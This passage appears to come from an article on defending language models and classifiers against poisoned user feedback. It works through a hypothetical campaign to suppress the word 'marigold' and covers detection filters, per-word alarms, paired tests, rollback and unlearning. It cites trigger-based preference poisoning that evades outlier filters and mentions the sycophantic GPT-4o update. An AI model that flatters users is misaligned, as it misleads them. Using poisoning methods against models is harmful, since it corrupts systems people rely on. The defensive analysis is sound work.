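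A campaign against one word would escape detection for the same reason. If one message in 1,000 mentions marigolds, there is a 78 percent chance that none of the five sets of 50 test messages contains the word. The company could add marigold sentences to every set, but only if it already suspected the word. Repeated training is also far too slow for a large language model with a million labels. An influence function estimates nearly the same quantity without retraining, though less exactly.

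Other filters look for unusual examples. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tested three such filters on poisoned preferences. One looks for examples that stand out in the model's internal representation, another for clusters of examples that push training in an unusual direction, and the third removes the examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability. All three missed most of the poisoned pairs.

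The attackers in that study chose which labels to reverse by training a model on clean data and using it to score every pair. When they also added a trigger phrase to the prompts, changing 0.5 percent of the data, or about 212 pairs, was enough to make the model produce harmful answers. With pairs chosen at random, they had to change 4 to 5 percent. Without a trigger, they had to reverse about 25 percent of the labels, even when they chose them well. That figure is for making a model harmful in general, and suppressing one rare word might take less. Volunteers with a thumbs-down button couldn't choose pairs this way, but randomly chosen poisoned pairs also escaped the filter for surprising examples.

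For a rare word, that filter could even help the attackers. In the earlier example with 40 honest comparisons and 200 hostile ones, only 20 of the 240 votes favored the answer with marigolds, and all 20 were honest. A reward model that had learned this pattern would have an error of ln 12, or about 2.5, on those 20 votes and about 0.09 on the rest, so the filter would remove the 20 honest votes first.

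A company can also check a data set for side effects that nobody planned. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes an audit of about 260,000 preference pairs that developers had carefully assembled. Training on them improved models' general performance but made the models more likely to comply with certain harmful requests.

### Testing a model before release

A reference test set is a fixed, vetted collection of examples that a new model must handle correctly before release. Bursztein recommends including both known attacks and normal content. The set can catch broad damage, but it doesn't test how the model handles words that are missing from it. If one text in 100,000 mentions marigolds, a random set of 10,000 texts will probably contain no mention of them. Wu and colleagues found that their models' scores on a general benchmark still rose after training on poisoned preferences.

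A company could cover more words by generating test sentences automatically. Twenty harmless sentences for each of 50,000 words make a million texts. A classifier that scores 1,000 texts a second would finish them in about 17 minutes. The company would need to exclude real slurs and have people check the words that scored unexpectedly high.

Bursztein also advises running the new model on the same live traffic as the old one, without acting on the new model's decisions, and comparing the results. To catch a change that affects only a rare word, the company has to compare the results word by word. Suppose a site gets 100 million posts a week and 10,000 of them mention marigolds. The old model would hide 100 of those and the new one 8,000. If nothing else changed, the share of all posts hidden would rise from 1 percent to 1.008 percent, which nobody would notice. Among posts that mention marigolds,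 it would rise from 1 percent to 80 percent.

An automatic alarm could detect such jumps. If the old model hides 5 of 500 sampled posts that contain a word and the new one hides 50, the probability of so large a rise by chance is less than one in a billion. An alarm set at that level would almost never go off by chance, even if the company monitored 50,000 words. A real change in the word's meaning could also trigger it, so a person would have to look at the posts.

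Developers should also compare each new model with a fixed older version. If weekly retraining raised the average score of marigold posts by 0.05 each time, the score would climb from 0.05 to 0.85 in 16 weeks without a large jump in any week. For chatbots, the alarm should go off when a word's use falls as well as when it rises, because users are much less likely to complain about a missing word than an overused one.

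### A paired test for "marigold"

Once a company suspects a word, it can test the word directly. For a classifier, it could write 100 harmless and 100 hostile sentences about marigolds, then copy them with "petunia" in place of "marigold". The two versions differ only in the flower, so a large gap between their results must come from the word. The numbers below illustrate three possible outcomes:

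| Classifier | Harmless sentences hidden (petunia, marigold) | Hostile sentences hidden (petunia, marigold) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 1, 1 | 80, 80 |
| Poisoned | 1, 60 | 80, 98 |
| Recognizes a real slur but uses context | 1, 3 | 80, 97 |

Most of the damage shows up in the harmless sentences, but the test also needs hostile ones, because otherwise a classifier that ignored all abuse would pass. Many of the sentences should be short, because a poisoned word has the most effect when there are few other words to outweigh it. The sentences should also cover other uses of the word, such as marigold as a surname or a color. The company should run the test on the previous model too, in case the new one also hides sentences about other flowers, such as petunias.

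To test a reward model, the company can have it score pairs of answers that differ only in whether they mention marigolds. The average difference in score estimates d, which the bloc's votes push down. To test the chatbot, the company can ask it gardening questions to which marigolds are a good answer. If the old model names them 80 percent of the time and the new one 27 percent, 100 answers from each would make the change obvious. A fall from 80 to 74 percent could easily be chance with 100 answers from each, but not with 1,000.

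### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would test new models for sycophancy and formally treat behavior problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to act on expert testers' impressions even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, improve its automated tests and user trials, and explain known limitations even for small updates.

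These changes would help most with faults that people notice in conversation. An expert might sense within an hour that a chatbot flatters too much, but could talk to it for a week without asking what to plant beside tomatoes. Early trials with volunteers would bring in more varied questions, though members of a bloc could volunteer too. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests will miss some problems and that real use helps it find subtle ones, so it also needs to be able to undo a release.

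### Delaying, rolling back and retraining

The simplest fix is to wait before training on new labels. During Operation Google, the surge of code words on 4chan subsided within days, so a four-week delay would have outlasted it. But the OK hoax came back about two months after it began, so no fixed delay is safe. Bursztein advises companies to have controls ready to delay or stop processing while they investigate.

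If a poisoned model is already in use, the company can return to an earlier version. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. A company that discovered the marigold problem six months late would lose six months of other improvements by rolling back. If the false labels were still in the data, the problem would also return at the next retraining.

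Removing the labels therefore matters more than restoring the old model, and for a rare word the company has to find nearly all of them. The next table uses the 40 honest and 200 hostile comparisons again, with a chatbot that originally names marigolds in 80 percent of its answers about tomatoes and a penalty strength β of 0.5:

| Repair | Votes for answers with and without the word | d | Answers naming marigolds |
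|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 and 220 | −2.40 | 3% |
| Remove 180 of the 200 hostile votes | 20 and 40 | −0.69 | 50% |
| Remove all the hostile votes | 20 and 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Switch all the hostile votes | 220 and 20 | 2.40 | 99.8% |

Removing 90 percent of the hostile votes would undo only part of the damage. Switching labels worked better than removing them in Xiao and Aranguri's study. But here it would make the chatbot recommend marigolds almost every time, because honest raters had no preference. If the company couldn't tell which votes were hostile, it could discard all 240 and pay vetted raters for 40 new ones.

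### The limits of unlearning

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of particular examples from a model that has already been trained. Methods that provably do this require a lot of computing, and according to Shan and colleagues, their performance degrades quickly as the number of examples grows. They were designed mainly to handle people's requests that a company remove their personal data, not to remove thousands of labels from a campaign.

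To trace poison, Shan and colleagues use a faster approximation. They train the model to give each label equal probability on the examples it should forget, while keeping its answers on the others. This doesn't guarantee that the examples' influence is gone. It is also the wrong target for repairing a classifier, because the model would learn to give a garden sentence a 50 percent chance of being offensive. Further training on correctly labeled marigold sentences would be a better repair, and the paired test could then check whether it had worked.

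None of these methods fixes other models that were trained using the poisoned model's output. The company may have used the classifier to remove text from another model's training data, or used the chatbot's answers as examples for its successor. To trace these effects, it would need records of which texts the classifier removed and which examples the chatbot wrote, as well as where the original labels came from. It should also restore the ordinary posts about marigolds that the classifier hid and label a sample of them as harmless, since the next model will need such examples to learn how people use the word.
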